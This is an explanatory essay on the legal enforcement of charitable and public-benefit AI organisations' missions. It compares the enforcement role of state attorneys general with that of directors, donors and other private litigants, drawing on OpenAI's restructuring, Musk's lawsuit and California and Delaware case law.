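# Who should hold charitable and public-benefit AI organisations to their missions: public officials or private litigants

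## What these organisations are and who may take them to court

Most companies that develop artificial intelligence exist to earn money for their owners, but a few organisations in the field have a different legal purpose. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still controls the company that runs its business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public benefit. Much smaller examples include the Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up as a nonprofit laboratory in 2014, and EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who released open language models, which became a nonprofit institute in 2023.

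Charitable and public-benefit AI organisations write their purpose into their founding documents. OpenAI's is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and it defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A stated purpose binds the people in charge only if someone can sue when they depart from it. In the United States, that has traditionally been the state attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, who is usually elected. Charity lawyers have long argued over whether donors, directors and others should also be able to sue.

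### Why a broken purpose has no obvious victim

When managers steal from an ordinary company, the shareholders lose money and can sue. They often bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder pursues a claim that belongs to the company because the managers will not. Without such suits, only the managers could bring the company's claims against themselves. Justice Ridgely (2008), in the Delaware Supreme Court decision *Schoon v. Smith*, explained that judges invented the derivative suit to prevent "an otherwise complete failure of justice".

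A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to a purpose, and the people who could benefit from that purpose are a large and shifting part of the public. If a charity that digs wells starts paying for concerts instead, no village can show that it would have received the next well. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, an even more diffuse group.

Donors who feel cheated generally cannot sue, because they have given the money away. In *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts*, the legal scholar Iris Goodwin writes that charities often take gifts restricted to one purpose and spend them on general operations or something else, and that most states leave it to the attorney general to object.

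### Charities, trusts and public benefit corporations

A charitable nonprofit corporation is a company without owners. It has a board, officers and staff, and it may charge for what it provides, but it may not distribute a surplus to anyone. California's Nonprofit Corporation Law, in force since 1980, also bars people whom the charity pays for other work, and their relatives, from making up a majority of the board. Delaware has no separate code for these bodies and applies its general corporation statute to "nonstock" corporations, which cannot issue shares. Under the statutory test given in the case note *Chancery Addresses Charitable Nonstock Corporations* (2012), a nonstock corporation is charitable if its members hold no interest in its profits or assets and it is exempt from federal tax under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code.

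The charitable trust is an older form, in which a settlor gives property for a stated purpose to trustees, who must hold and use it as the trust document directs. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 dispute over a family foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court stressed that the choice between trust and corporation has consequences. Trust law almost entirely forbids trustees from doing business with the trust on their own account. A founder who chooses a corporation instead makes an outright gift to it and gets the looser rules of company law. Under those rules, directors may do business with the charity if independent directors approve or a court finds the terms fair. California's statutes blur the distinction by using the phrase "breach of a charitable trust" even where the defendant is a corporation.

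The looser rules have a limit. The court in *Oberly* held that those who control a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and that an act posing a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is outside the corporation's powers. Short of that, a court will not second-guess a decision that is valid on its face. Even a plaintiff who clearly has the right to sue must therefore show more than that the board chose badly, and that looks hard to do when the purpose is as broad as OpenAI's.

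Unlike a charity, a Delaware PBC has shareholders and may pay them dividends. Not for Private Gain (2025), a coalition of lawyers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, pointed out in an open letter that a PBC's directors owe its intended beneficiaries no duty that the beneficiaries, or anyone acting for them, can enforce. Only shareholders can sue over how the board balances profit with the public benefit.

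The term "public benefit corporation" means different things in California and Delaware. California sometimes uses it as a short form of "nonprofit public benefit corporation", its name for an ordinary charitable corporation. California's *Government Code section 12598* gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for protecting the assets of charitable trusts and "public benefit corporations", meaning charities. It gives the attorney general no such responsibility for a Delaware PBC like Anthropic.

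Anthropic addresses the enforcement problem through its governance structure. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to appoint some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. In March 2024, the corporate-law scholar Roberto Tallarita credited AI companies that adopt such structures with recognising that nobody can effectively enforce a social purpose in a conventional company. But he thought that shielding a board from investors only shifts the problem, because somebody still has to hold the board to its mission.

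### OpenAI's three structures

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. It raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not for Private Gain. In 2019, needing far more capital, it created a for-profit subsidiary under the charity's control and capped investors' returns, initially at 100 times their investment, according to Verfassungsblog's *Musk v. Altman* (2026). In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business free of the charity's control. In 2025, it dropped the plan to end that control. Since October 2025, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has had the right to appoint the whole board of OpenAI Group, a PBC with no cap on investors' returns.

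### Standing

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. It does not depend on whether the claim is a good one, so a plaintiff with overwhelming evidence can lose before any judge considers that evidence. In *Schoon*, the court restated Delaware's usual test, which requires the plaintiff to have an interest distinct from the one the general public shares. The test is meant to keep out what the court called "mere intermeddlers".

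Charities fit this test badly. A purpose counts as charitable because the public shares in it, so the feature that makes OpenAI's mission charitable also disqualifies nearly everyone the mission is meant to serve. English courts of chancery began enforcing charitable trusts for the poor and for churches, and relied on the Crown's attorney general to represent the public. American states adopted this arrangement. State laws differ in detail, but all give the attorney general authority to protect charitable assets, according to *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021), the handbook of the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The states disagree about who else may sue.

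### California

Before 1980, California's statutes named only the attorney general as someone who could sue to enforce a charity's mission. The state's courts required a person objecting to the use of trust property to have "some definite interest in the property". The California Supreme Court quoted that rule in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964) and held that a minority of a charity's trustees could sue the majority for diverting the charity's assets. The attorney general had neither sued nor given the minority permission to sue.

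The legislature widened the door in 1978, with effect from 1980. Under the California Legislature's *Corporations Code section 5142*, the following may sue to stop or remedy a breach of charitable trust:

- the corporation itself, or a member suing in its name
- an officer of the corporation
- a director
- a person with "a reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets concerned
- the attorney general, or anyone to whom the attorney general grants relator status

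A reversionary interest is a right to get property back if a condition is not met. A relator is a private party whom the attorney general allows to sue in the public's name. The attorney general can take over or drop the relator's case. Plaintiffs in the first four groups need no permission, but the attorney general must receive notice of their suits and may join them.

For donors, the important question is whether they have a contractual interest in how the charity spends their gift. A donor who gives unconditionally has none, but one who obtained a binding promise about the gift's use may have one. Disputes over a donor's right to sue therefore tend to centre on what the charity promised years earlier and how it worded the promise.

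Two neighbouring sections allow fewer people to sue. Section 5233, on directors who profit from dealings with their own charity, excludes people with a contractual or property interest and requires the attorney general to be a party to any private suit. Under section 5223, a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general may sue to remove a director for fraud, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty. A donor with a written promise could therefore ask a court to stop a diversion of assets, but could not use either section against the directors responsible.

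Section 5142 also limits the remedies a winning plaintiff can get. A court may cancel or block a contract only if every party to it is before the court, no party has paid value in good faith without actual notice of the trust restriction, and the result is fair. This matters a good deal for an AI developer, because any departure from its purpose is likely to involve large contracts with investors and suppliers. If the other side paid before the plaintiff sued and did not know of the restriction, the contract may stand.

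The list does not include rivals, customers, the public or employees who are not officers. Judges have made one exception outside the statute, which sometimes lets a person with a special interest in a charitable trust sue to enforce it, but this exception can be narrow. In a case summarised by the law firm Severson, a regional group of Narcotics Anonymous sued the body that holds the fellowship's publications in trust. The group lost because it had not created the trust, and because the special-interest rule covers only trusts that their creator cannot revoke.

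Directors are the most promising private plaintiffs on the list because they see the accounts and attend the meetings, but they can easily lose their seats. Debra Turner was a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a California charity named for her late partner. In May 2017 she sued her four fellow directors over the settlement of a claim by the founder's disinherited son. At the board election that November, the four nominated one another but no one nominated Turner. The lower courts then dismissed her case because she was no longer a director.

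In *Turner v. Victoria*, a unanimous California Supreme Court reversed that result in an opinion by Chief Justice Guerrero (2023). The statutes let a director "bring an action", and Turner was a director when she brought hers. A contrary rule would have allowed directors accused of wrongdoing to end a lawsuit by voting out the person who filed it. The ruling protects only directors who sue before they lose their seats. Section 5142 has no provision for former directors to start a suit, but the *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, a statement of principles by legal scholars that does not bind courts, would let some do so if they lost their seats for trying to correct the harm.

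In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and within days he was back and most of those directors were leaving. Under the California rule, any of them who wanted to sue over the charity's purpose would have had only those few days to file.

### Delaware

Delaware has no comparable statutory list, and the rules come from judges. The leading case concerns a medical research institute that Howard Hughes founded in 1953. Hughes made himself its sole trustee and died in 1976 without naming a successor. Two members of its executive committee came to dominate it, and in 1978 the committee purported to abolish the office of trustee and take over its powers. The attorney general and the administrator of Hughes's estate sued together.

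In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), Chancellor Marvel dismissed the estate's administrator from the case and left the attorney general to continue alone. He held that neither a donor who has given up all interest in a gift nor the donor's estate has standing to sue over its later use. He added that the attorney general has "the exclusive power to bring actions to enforce charitable trusts".

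The court in *Oberly* relied on *Wier* twelve years later. Delaware's attorney general had argued, against the apparent interest of his own office, that beneficiaries should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court answered that Delaware law gives that official the burden of protecting them. It added that if directors have a personal interest in a transaction and the attorney general does not challenge it, the attorney general in effect ratifies it on the beneficiaries' behalf. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2026) was still citing *Oberly* for the attorney general's duty in April 2026.

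"Exclusive" is probably too strong a word for current law, however, because of *Oberly* itself. The plaintiffs included relatives whom Fred Kirby, the foundation's controlling member, had removed from its board. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that, as ousted directors, they could ask a judge to review his conduct, but it limited the review to harm or danger to the foundation and its beneficiaries, and to any personal benefit to him or his family. They lost because they could prove neither.

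Vice Chancellor Glasscock's decision in *Gassis v. Corkery* (2014) was much less favourable to a former director than Turner was. Bishop Macram Max Gassis was the public face of a charity for Sudan whose certificate named the people of the Nuba Mountains in particular. He fell out with the rest of the board, partly over the charity's spending in other regions, and the board voted to remove him. Glasscock found the removal valid and held that the bishop therefore had no standing to challenge who sat on the board. He kept the claims about breach of duty for a separate opinion, so this decision covers only the dispute over board seats.

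Whether a sitting director can sue on a charity's behalf is uncertain. In *Schoon*, the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director of a for-profit company bring a derivative suit, reasoning that the stockholders could bring one. A charity has no stockholders, so a court could let its director sue. It could equally refuse because the attorney general takes the stockholders' place, as *Oberly* suggests.

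The table sets the two states side by side for claims that a charity has abandoned its purpose or misused its assets.

| Possible plaintiff | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes | Yes, and the main enforcer by far |
| Current director | Yes | Unsettled; no statute grants the right, and *Schoon* denies it in for-profit companies |
| Former director | May continue a suit begun while in office (*Turner*); section 5142 gives no right to begin one afterwards | Limited review in *Oberly*; no standing to contest the board's membership after a valid removal (*Gassis*) |
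| Donor | Only with a reversionary, contractual or property interest | Not after an outright gift (*Wier*) |
| Employee | Only if also an officer | No, on the rule in *Wier* |
| Rival | Not as a rival | No, on the rule in *Wier* |
| Member of the public | No | No, on the rule in *Wier* |

In California, people in the lower rows can still apply to become relators, and a few may qualify through a special interest. One person can also fit several rows. Musk gave OpenAI money, sat on its board until 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. His lawsuit relied on his role as a donor. According to Verfassungsblog, he argued that he and others had given on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a public-interest organisation.

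It is partly unsettled which column applies to OpenAI. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation with its main operations in California, and the attorneys general of both states have treated it as subject to their supervision. A private plaintiff may not be able to rely on both states' laws. Section 5142 is part of California's Nonprofit Corporation Law and refers to "the corporation", so a director of the Foundation would first have to persuade a judge that the section covers a charity formed in another state. If it does not, the director would have to rely on Delaware's unsettled rule.

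## The case for leaving enforcement to public officials

Delaware and California both leave most enforcement of a charity's purpose to an elected official. Some of this is habit inherited from England, but there is also an argument for it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who run a charity owe their duty to the public at large.
2. Whoever enforces that duty has to decide which breaches to pursue, what to demand and when to settle.
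3. Those decisions affect the whole public, so only someone answerable to the public may make them.
4. Therefore only public officials should enforce a charity's purpose.

Few people dispute that the attorney general represents the public's interest in charities. *Charitable Trusts and Organizations and the Role of Pennsylvania's Attorney General* (2018), a guide for Pennsylvania lawyers, collects that state's decisions on the point. In *Pruner Estate* (1957), the court called the general public the beneficiary of charitable trusts and reasoned that private parties therefore have too little financial interest to oversee them. Thirty years later, another Pennsylvania court held that the attorney general may object even where the charity has not, because he represents a broader interest. The Delaware Department of Justice applied the same idea to OpenAI in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI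 recapitalization* (2025), which described the attorney general as the representative of "all of humanity".

Musk's lawsuit illustrates the second premise. In an April 2026 court filing, OpenAI (2026) said that in January Musk had named a single remedy, a payment of more than $100 billion from the OpenAI charity to himself. On April 7, three weeks before trial, he proposed that any money go to the charity instead. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the charity's board, undo the October 2025 restructuring and retain authority over OpenAI's future product releases and fundraising. OpenAI wrote the filing to defeat these requests, and Musk's lawyer told the press that the aim had always been to recover the charity's property. Even so, Musk alone decided whether the lawsuit would seek money from the charity or for it.

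Cases like this support the third premise. A court order covering OpenAI's product releases would affect a very large number of people who had no part in requesting it. Voters can remove an attorney general who seeks the wrong order, but they have no such power over a donor who sues.

### From the English Crown to the American Restatements

English law generally treated a trust as valid only if it had beneficiaries who could hold the trustees to their duties, and a charitable trust usually had none, according to an excerpt from the draft *Restatement* on charitable nonprofits on The ALI Adviser, a website of the American Law Institute. The Crown's attorney general therefore came to represent the public. The legal basis for this role was the king's position as *parens patriae*, or parent of the country, who protected subjects unable to protect themselves.

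Before 1601, only the attorney general could start proceedings in most cases, and he usually had more pressing things to do. According to *Statutory Machinery For Supervising Charities* (1972), the resulting inefficiency led Parliament to pass the Statute of Charitable Uses that year. The statute empowered commissioners, acting in groups of four or more, to order compensation from anyone who broke a charitable trust or defrauded it. Parliament's first response to the problem of busy attorneys general was therefore to appoint more public enforcers.

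Lord Eldon gave the classic statement of the rule in 1818, in *The Attorney-General, at The Relation of W Izard v Brown*. He said that the king has a duty "to protect property devoted to charitable uses" and performs it through the attorney general. Izard had brought the case as a relator, so even the traditional English system allowed private people to initiate cases with official permission.

American courts were slow to accept the rule. In his 1790 will, Silas Hart of Virginia left property to a Baptist association. The US Supreme Court refused to uphold the gift in 1819 because it thought courts could not enforce such a vague charitable gift without the 1601 statute, which Virginia had repealed. No attorney general was a party, so the Court left open whether the government could have stepped in as *parens patriae*. Historians then found that charitable trusts were much older than the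 statute. The Court accepted this in *Vidal v. Girard's Executors* (1844) and held that such trusts were valid even in states that had repealed the English law, as Gift Planning History's *The 1000-Year History of Charitable Trusts* (2022) recounts. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), Massachusetts's highest court adopted Eldon's formula almost word for word. The trust-law scholar Charles Rounds treats that passage as the foundation of a state attorney general's authority, but adds that others may sue in some circumstances.

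Modern summaries of the law also do not treat public enforcement as exclusive. An undated American text, *The Attorney General's Duties Concerning Charitable Trusts*, calls the attorney general "the, or at least a, proper party" to bring such cases. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, published in 2012, says that "only" certain people may sue to enforce a charitable trust, but its list includes trustees, settlors and people with a special interest as well as public officers. The previous *Restatement*, from 1959, did not give settlors that right. Anyone who defends exclusive public enforcement as the settled tradition therefore has to explain why these summaries leave room for private enforcement, and why the *Restatement* has widened it.

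### The practical advantages

A public enforcer can gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. The draft *Restatement* gives attorneys general the power to investigate, call witnesses and issue subpoenas. Private litigants normally have to file a lawsuit and defend it against a motion to dismiss before they can obtain much evidence. Tallarita noted this weakness in Musk's original complaint, in which Musk relied on the little that was public about OpenAI's workings and guessed at the rest. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to hand over documents for a consumer-protection investigation without any lawsuit. For its charity review, Delaware hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse OpenAI's plans. Few donors could commission such an analysis with the company's cooperation.

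Attorneys general also avoid disputes over standing. A Pennsylvania court said in 2009 that the attorney general "always has standing in any case involving a charity", and the state's trust code lets him bring an enforcement case "at any time". But Musk lost three of his original 26 claims because the judge held that he could not sue on the charity's behalf. Luís Calderón Gómez, a tax-law scholar quoted in *Elon Musk's chances against OpenAI look grim* (Hetzner, 2024), thought a case brought by the state would have a far better chance than Musk's.

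A third advantage is consistency. OpenAI's mission is vague enough for well-meaning plaintiffs to want opposite things from it. In 2024 Musk asked a court to make OpenAI publish the research behind its GPT-4 model, while the consumer group Public Citizen wanted California's attorney general to reserve the rights to any artificial general intelligence for humanity. Some people who worry about dangerous models would consider publication a breach of the mission. A charity sued separately by each camp could face incompatible orders or settle with whichever plaintiff asked for least.

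Officials have faced a version of that last problem in consumer law. In 2019 a company tried to use a private class action settlement against a separate case by Minnesota's attorney general. Delaware filed a brief opposing the attempt, and the attorneys general of 35 other states and the District of Columbia signed it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings, DOJ Fight Corporate Abuse of Class Action Settlements* (2019). A charity could similarly settle a suit brought by a friendly donor and try to use the settlement against an attorney general's case.

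However, public enforcement does not guarantee a single position. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection. Those subjects are separate from OpenAI's charitable purpose, on which only Delaware and California have taken the lead. The two states' offices chose to coordinate their reviews in 2024 and 2025. If their future attorneys general disagreed, OpenAI would face the same problem of conflicting demands, though from fewer people.

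Finally, a charity that defends itself against a lawsuit spends money meant for its purpose, even if it wins. The Pennsylvania guide says that the attorney general must weigh the cost of enforcement against the likely benefit and will typically prefer the cheapest adequate option. He also stays out of contested board elections and disputes over bylaws unless they involve something like theft, waste or diversion of assets. Private litigants have less reason to hold back, particularly if they compete with the charity or dislike its managers. According to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the attorney general refused to join the case partly because Musk seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes.

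This last advantage is real but somewhat overstated for an organisation of OpenAI's size. Legal fees that would close a small museum are a minor expense for OpenAI, one of the richest charities in the world. A remedy like the one Musk sought in January 2026 is a larger danger, but judges can refuse to grant it.

### Delaware's brief in Musk's case

In November 2024, Musk asked a federal court in California to block OpenAI's planned restructuring until trial. Part of his argument was that OpenAI had not received approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware and might never get it.

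Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun reviewing the plan on October 9. She responded to Musk's motion with an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported it on January 2, 2025. The brief informed the judge that Jennings was reviewing the plan on the public's behalf and was in discussions with OpenAI. It listed the questions she was asking:

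- Would the restructuring destroy or impair the charitable purpose of OpenAI's assets?
- Would the new for-profit company keep to that purpose, if it remained tied to the charity?
- Were the directors meeting their duties?
- Were the price and the process entirely fair, if Delaware's strict fairness test applied?

Jennings described her office as "well-positioned" to judge how best to serve the charity's beneficiaries. If she was not satisfied, she would ask OpenAI to change the terms or seek an injunction. She took no position on Musk's request.

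Musk replied that the investigation was welcome but late, and that it could not protect the plaintiffs' interests. Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025) paraphrases him as saying that Delaware had already "dropped the regulatory ball". He had a point about his own claims, because an attorney general does not represent a donor who says that someone defrauded him, or a competitor such as xAI. But these are private grievances, and they do not settle who should speak for the charity's beneficiaries.

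Jennings's brief describes the public enforcer's competence well, but she did not claim exclusive power. She could have argued that Musk had no right to raise the charity's purpose at all, or asked the judge to wait for her review, and she did neither. The judge denied the injunction in March 2025 for other reasons, mainly because she thought it a toss-up whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust.

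OpenAI went much further after both states accepted a revised plan. Swift (2025) reported that in November 2025 the company accused Musk of trying to "usurp" the authority of the two attorneys general. In the April 2026 filing, it added that his proposed remedies would displace their continuing supervision. A defendant prefers an enforcer it has already reached an agreement with, so these arguments deserve less weight than they would if an official made them.

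### The Internal Revenue Service

In several common-law countries, other regulators have emerged alongside the attorney general because his scrutiny is limited. *Guardians of the Charitable Realm*, a comparative study of charity supervision, includes tax authorities among them. In the United States, the federal enforcer is the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

The IRS's power over charities comes from tax exemption. An exempt charity pays no income tax on its charitable activities, and its donors can usually deduct their gifts. In return, it must operate for charitable or similar purposes and must not let insiders profit from its earnings. Lawfare describes OpenAI as having committed itself to a specific purpose to receive benefits such as this one. The exemption also strengthens the first premise of the argument for public enforcement, since taxpayers have in effect helped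 pay for the charity.

The IRS can revoke a charity's tax exemption if the charity breaks the conditions. In 1996, Congress added a narrower penalty for insiders who take excessive pay or other benefits from a charity. They owe a tax of 25 percent of the excess, and a further 200 percent if they do not correct the transaction in time. This penalty is often more sensible than revocation, because correction generally means returning the money to the charity.

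The IRS's powers are not well suited to enforcing a particular mission. The IRS checks whether a charity's activities are charitable, a category that covers many activities. If the OpenAI Foundation abandoned the purpose in its certificate concerning artificial general intelligence and gave all its money to hospitals, it could well keep its tax exemption. If the IRS revoked the exemption, the charity would pay more tax and lose deductible donations, but its directors would stay in office. The IRS cannot order directors to follow the mission or cancel a transaction, whereas a state attorney general can ask a court to do both.

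Outsiders have little influence over the IRS. In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that poor patients lacked standing to challenge the agency's lenient treatment of hospitals that turned them away. Tax confidentiality rules usually prevent the public from learning whether the IRS is examining a charity. A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic has no charitable exemption, so this oversight doesn't apply to it.

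### A say or a monopoly?

The four-step argument does not quite establish its conclusion. Suppose that a former director could sue OpenAI, but had to notify the attorney general, who could join the case, oppose the remedy or block a settlement. A judge would decide the case, and an elected official would have a say in every decision that affects the public. This arrangement would satisfy most of what the third premise requires without giving anyone a monopoly on enforcement.

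American law already gives the attorney general a role in charity cases that others bring. The draft *Restatement* requires notice to the attorney general of every court proceeding that affects charitable assets, and gives him a right to intervene. Pennsylvania's courts have called him "an indispensable party" to every case that affects a charitable trust. Both rules would have little purpose if nobody else could ever bring a case.

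To justify giving officials the sole right to enforce, rather than just a say in private suits, defenders must also show that private suits do harm that an official cannot prevent by taking part in them. One reasonable argument is that taking part costs money. An office that has decided to leave a minor breach alone must now send lawyers to someone else's case, so the private litigant ends up setting the office's priorities.

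The other argument concerns bargaining, since most enforcement ends without a judgment. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) credits an investigation and "extensive negotiations" for the concessions OpenAI made. A charity will concede more if the official can promise that the settlement closes the matter. If any donor can reopen it, that promise is worth less, and the public may get worse terms. For example, Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that, the day after the two states announced their decisions, Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, promised to keep fighting and said that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal".

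The bargaining argument seems to me the better of the two, but it supports a narrower rule than exclusive power.

A legislature could bar private suits over any matter an attorney general has settled with a judge's approval, while still allowing them where officials have done nothing.

### When an official decides not to act

When only public officials can enforce a mission, their failure to act matters much more. American judges rarely order an enforcer to bring a case. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court presumed that courts may not review a federal agency's refusal to enforce, and state courts generally show attorneys general similar deference. In Delaware, under *Oberly*, an attorney general who leaves a self-interested transaction unchallenged in effect ratifies it. An official can therefore settle a matter for the beneficiaries by doing nothing, without any explanation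 or appeal.

Outsiders may not know that officials have made a decision. When Hetzner asked California's attorney general about Public Citizen's complaint in 2024, his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Confidentiality protects investigations, but it also prevents outsiders from telling a careful decision that nothing was wrong from neglect. People can petition the attorney general to act, but they cannot make him do so. A coalition petitioned him in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, which asked him to investigate OpenAI and sue.

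Defenders reply that somebody has to ration public money, and that judges know less than the attorney general about the other cases competing for it. They can also point out that if one attorney general does not act, another may. A successor may take up the case, and the attorneys general of two states oversee OpenAI.

Oversight by a second state is a real safeguard, but waiting for a new attorney general is a poor one when the organisation develops AI. In April 2026 OpenAI argued that it was too late to undo a restructuring barely six months old, because investors and business partners had made arrangements based on it. A new attorney general might take office years after a restructuring, when the company could have released several generations of models.

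Elections are also a weak check on this duty. Delaware's voters choose their attorney general every four years, according to State AG Report, and most of them probably have crime and consumer fraud in mind. The beneficiaries of OpenAI's mission live everywhere, and almost none of them can vote in Delaware or California. The concessions that California's attorney general announced in October 2025 included a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California, which is a sensible goal for a Californian official but does little for beneficiaries elsewhere.

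Defenders can fairly answer that donors and rivals are not accountable even to Delaware's voters, and that a partly accountable representative is better than an unaccountable one. This is a good reason to give the official the leading role, but a weaker reason to exclude everyone else when the official does nothing, because then nobody represents the beneficiaries.

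## The case for letting private parties sue

Most people who favour private suits would keep the attorney general's role. They want others to be able to sue too, in case the attorney general's office is busy, badly informed or wrong.

### One office and 110,000 charities

California's attorney general has made part of the case for private suits. When *Turner v. Victoria* reached the California Supreme Court, he filed a brief on Turner's side, saying that he cannot "work alone" in enforcing charity law. Chief Justice Guerrero noted that the state had more than 110,000 registered charities, holding over $850 billion. The attorney general added that he cannot know how a charity uses its money as intimately as its directors do. He also had a practical motive, since he expected his office to have more suits to supervise if the court turned away directors like Turner. His support is still more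 persuasive than that of a donor seeking the power to sue, because he was arguing to share power he already held.

Outsiders are also slow to learn what happens inside a charity. Boards typically choose their own successors. *Members as Monitors* (Arom 2020) quotes the corporate-law scholar George Dent as writing that nonprofit directors who obey the law "need only satisfy themselves". An attorney general therefore often depends on someone close to the charity to report problems. At an AI developer, that person would probably be a director who had read the board papers or an employee who had seen managers cut a safety test short.

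A director or an employee who learns of a problem first can report it to the attorney general, so early knowledge alone does not justify a right to sue. The right matters when the attorney general does not act on the report or judges it by the wrong standard.

Both happened in *Holt*, a 1964 California case. Since 1914, the College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons had trained osteopaths, who emphasised the muscles and skeleton and manual treatment. In 1961 its board resolved to change its name and seek accreditation as a conventional medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued the other 23. The attorney general had reviewed the plan and declined to act because the changes "would not be detrimental to the public interest".

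Justice Traynor (1964), in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, called this test "clearly incorrect". A charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them, even if the public would also benefit from a different use. Traynor added that the attorney general had claimed not to know whether the trustees were diverting assets, yet had concluded that there was no need to sue. The court held only that the three could sue and that their allegations, if true, described a breach of trust. It did not decide whether the trustees had committed one. Justice McComb dissented because the legislature had given the power to sue to the attorney general alone and could change the law if it wished. The legislature changed the law fourteen years later, in the direction Traynor preferred.

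An attorney general could easily accept an AI charity's restructuring because it would be good for the state's economy, or even for most users, without asking whether it served the purpose in the charity's certificate of incorporation. If only the attorney general can sue, nobody else can ask a court to decide that question.

### The Smithers settlement

The fullest account of what a private plaintiff can add comes from a New York case, *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center*. Justice Ellerin (2001) set out the plaintiff's allegations, which the court had to assume were true at that stage.

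In 1971 R. Brinkley Smithers, a recovered alcoholic, promised the hospital $10 million for an alcoholism treatment centre. The hospital spent $1 million of it on a building in Manhattan, away from its wards. Smithers stopped paying in 1978 because he thought the hospital was breaking the terms. He completed the gift in 1983, after the hospital's president accepted his written restrictions. Smithers died in 1994, and the next year the hospital announced that it would sell the building and move the patients into a hospital ward. It also told his widow, Adele, to cancel a fundraising gala she had spent more than two years organising.

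She demanded to see the accounts. The hospital resisted, then disclosed that it had been spending endowment money on other things. She told the attorney general, who investigated, and the hospital returned nearly $5 million, but not the income the fund had lost in the meantime.

In 1998, after talks with Mrs Smithers had failed, the attorney general reached a settlement that let the hospital sell the building if it put $1 million of the proceeds into the gift fund. The building was worth about $15 million by then, so the hospital would have kept most of the gain for general use. New York law required a judge to approve this arrangement, but neither side asked one to. Shortly before signing, the hospital had closed the centre's detoxification unit without telling the attorney general, who found out from the papers in Mrs Smithers's lawsuit.

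She had sued as representative of her husband's estate two months after the settlement, and the trial court dismissed the case for lack of standing. While her appeal was pending, a newly elected attorney general supported her call for a hearing. He then negotiated a second settlement, which would give the gift fund all the net proceeds and the lost income, and returned to his predecessor's position that she had no right to sue. Ellerin and the majority held that she did, and that donors and the attorney general should both have standing.

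Justice Friedman dissented. Smithers himself had agreed to a sale in 1981, and the second settlement met nearly all of his widow's complaints. By then she mainly objected to the sale itself and to the hospital's freedom to spend the money on treating other addictions. Friedman thought that courts need a firm rule against plaintiffs with nothing at stake, even when a particular plaintiff means well.

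Friedman may have been right about the terms of the second settlement, but Mrs Smithers had already sued when the attorney general negotiated it. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from her lawsuit and how much from the election of a new attorney general. Still, without the suit, the first settlement would probably have ended the matter. The earlier $5 million is weaker evidence for private standing, because she obtained it by complaining to an official, which anyone may do.

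Critics of OpenAI's restructuring also object that no judge reviewed it. In a 2026 opinion article for GeekWire, Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, complained that the two attorneys general had accepted the restructuring "without judicial review". He thought they had avoided a fight because each had only one charity bureau to take on the most valuable private company in history. Etzioni is a retained expert for the plaintiffs in a copyright case against OpenAI, and he offers no direct evidence of the officials' motives. He also calls for more public enforcement, by federal agencies and Congress, and does not propose a new right for private parties to sue.

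A legislature could address his complaint by requiring a judge to approve every settlement between an attorney general and a charity. This would help, but the judge would hear from two parties who both wanted approval. In *Smithers* it took an outsider to point out the closed unit and the missing $14 million. An outsider could do that with a right to object to the settlement, which is narrower than a right to sue.

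A right to object to a settlement, however, is no help when there is no settlement. If only one office can sue, that right can be lost through neglect, a missed deadline or a bad bargain. The office may also change its position, as New York's attorney general did twice during one appeal. Letting a second person sue protects against these risks, but it is worthwhile only if that protection outweighs its drawbacks.

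### Three kinds of private claim

The cost depends on what the private party is claiming. People who argue about "private standing" are often talking about different lawsuits:

- **Enforcing the terms of a gift.** A donor complains that the charity has not used the donor's own money as it agreed to.
- **Enforcing the charity's whole purpose.** Someone complains that the charity has abandoned its mission, whatever it promised to any particular donor.
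- **Suing on the charity's behalf.** The plaintiff brings a claim that belongs to the charity, usually against its own directors, much as a shareholder does in a derivative suit.

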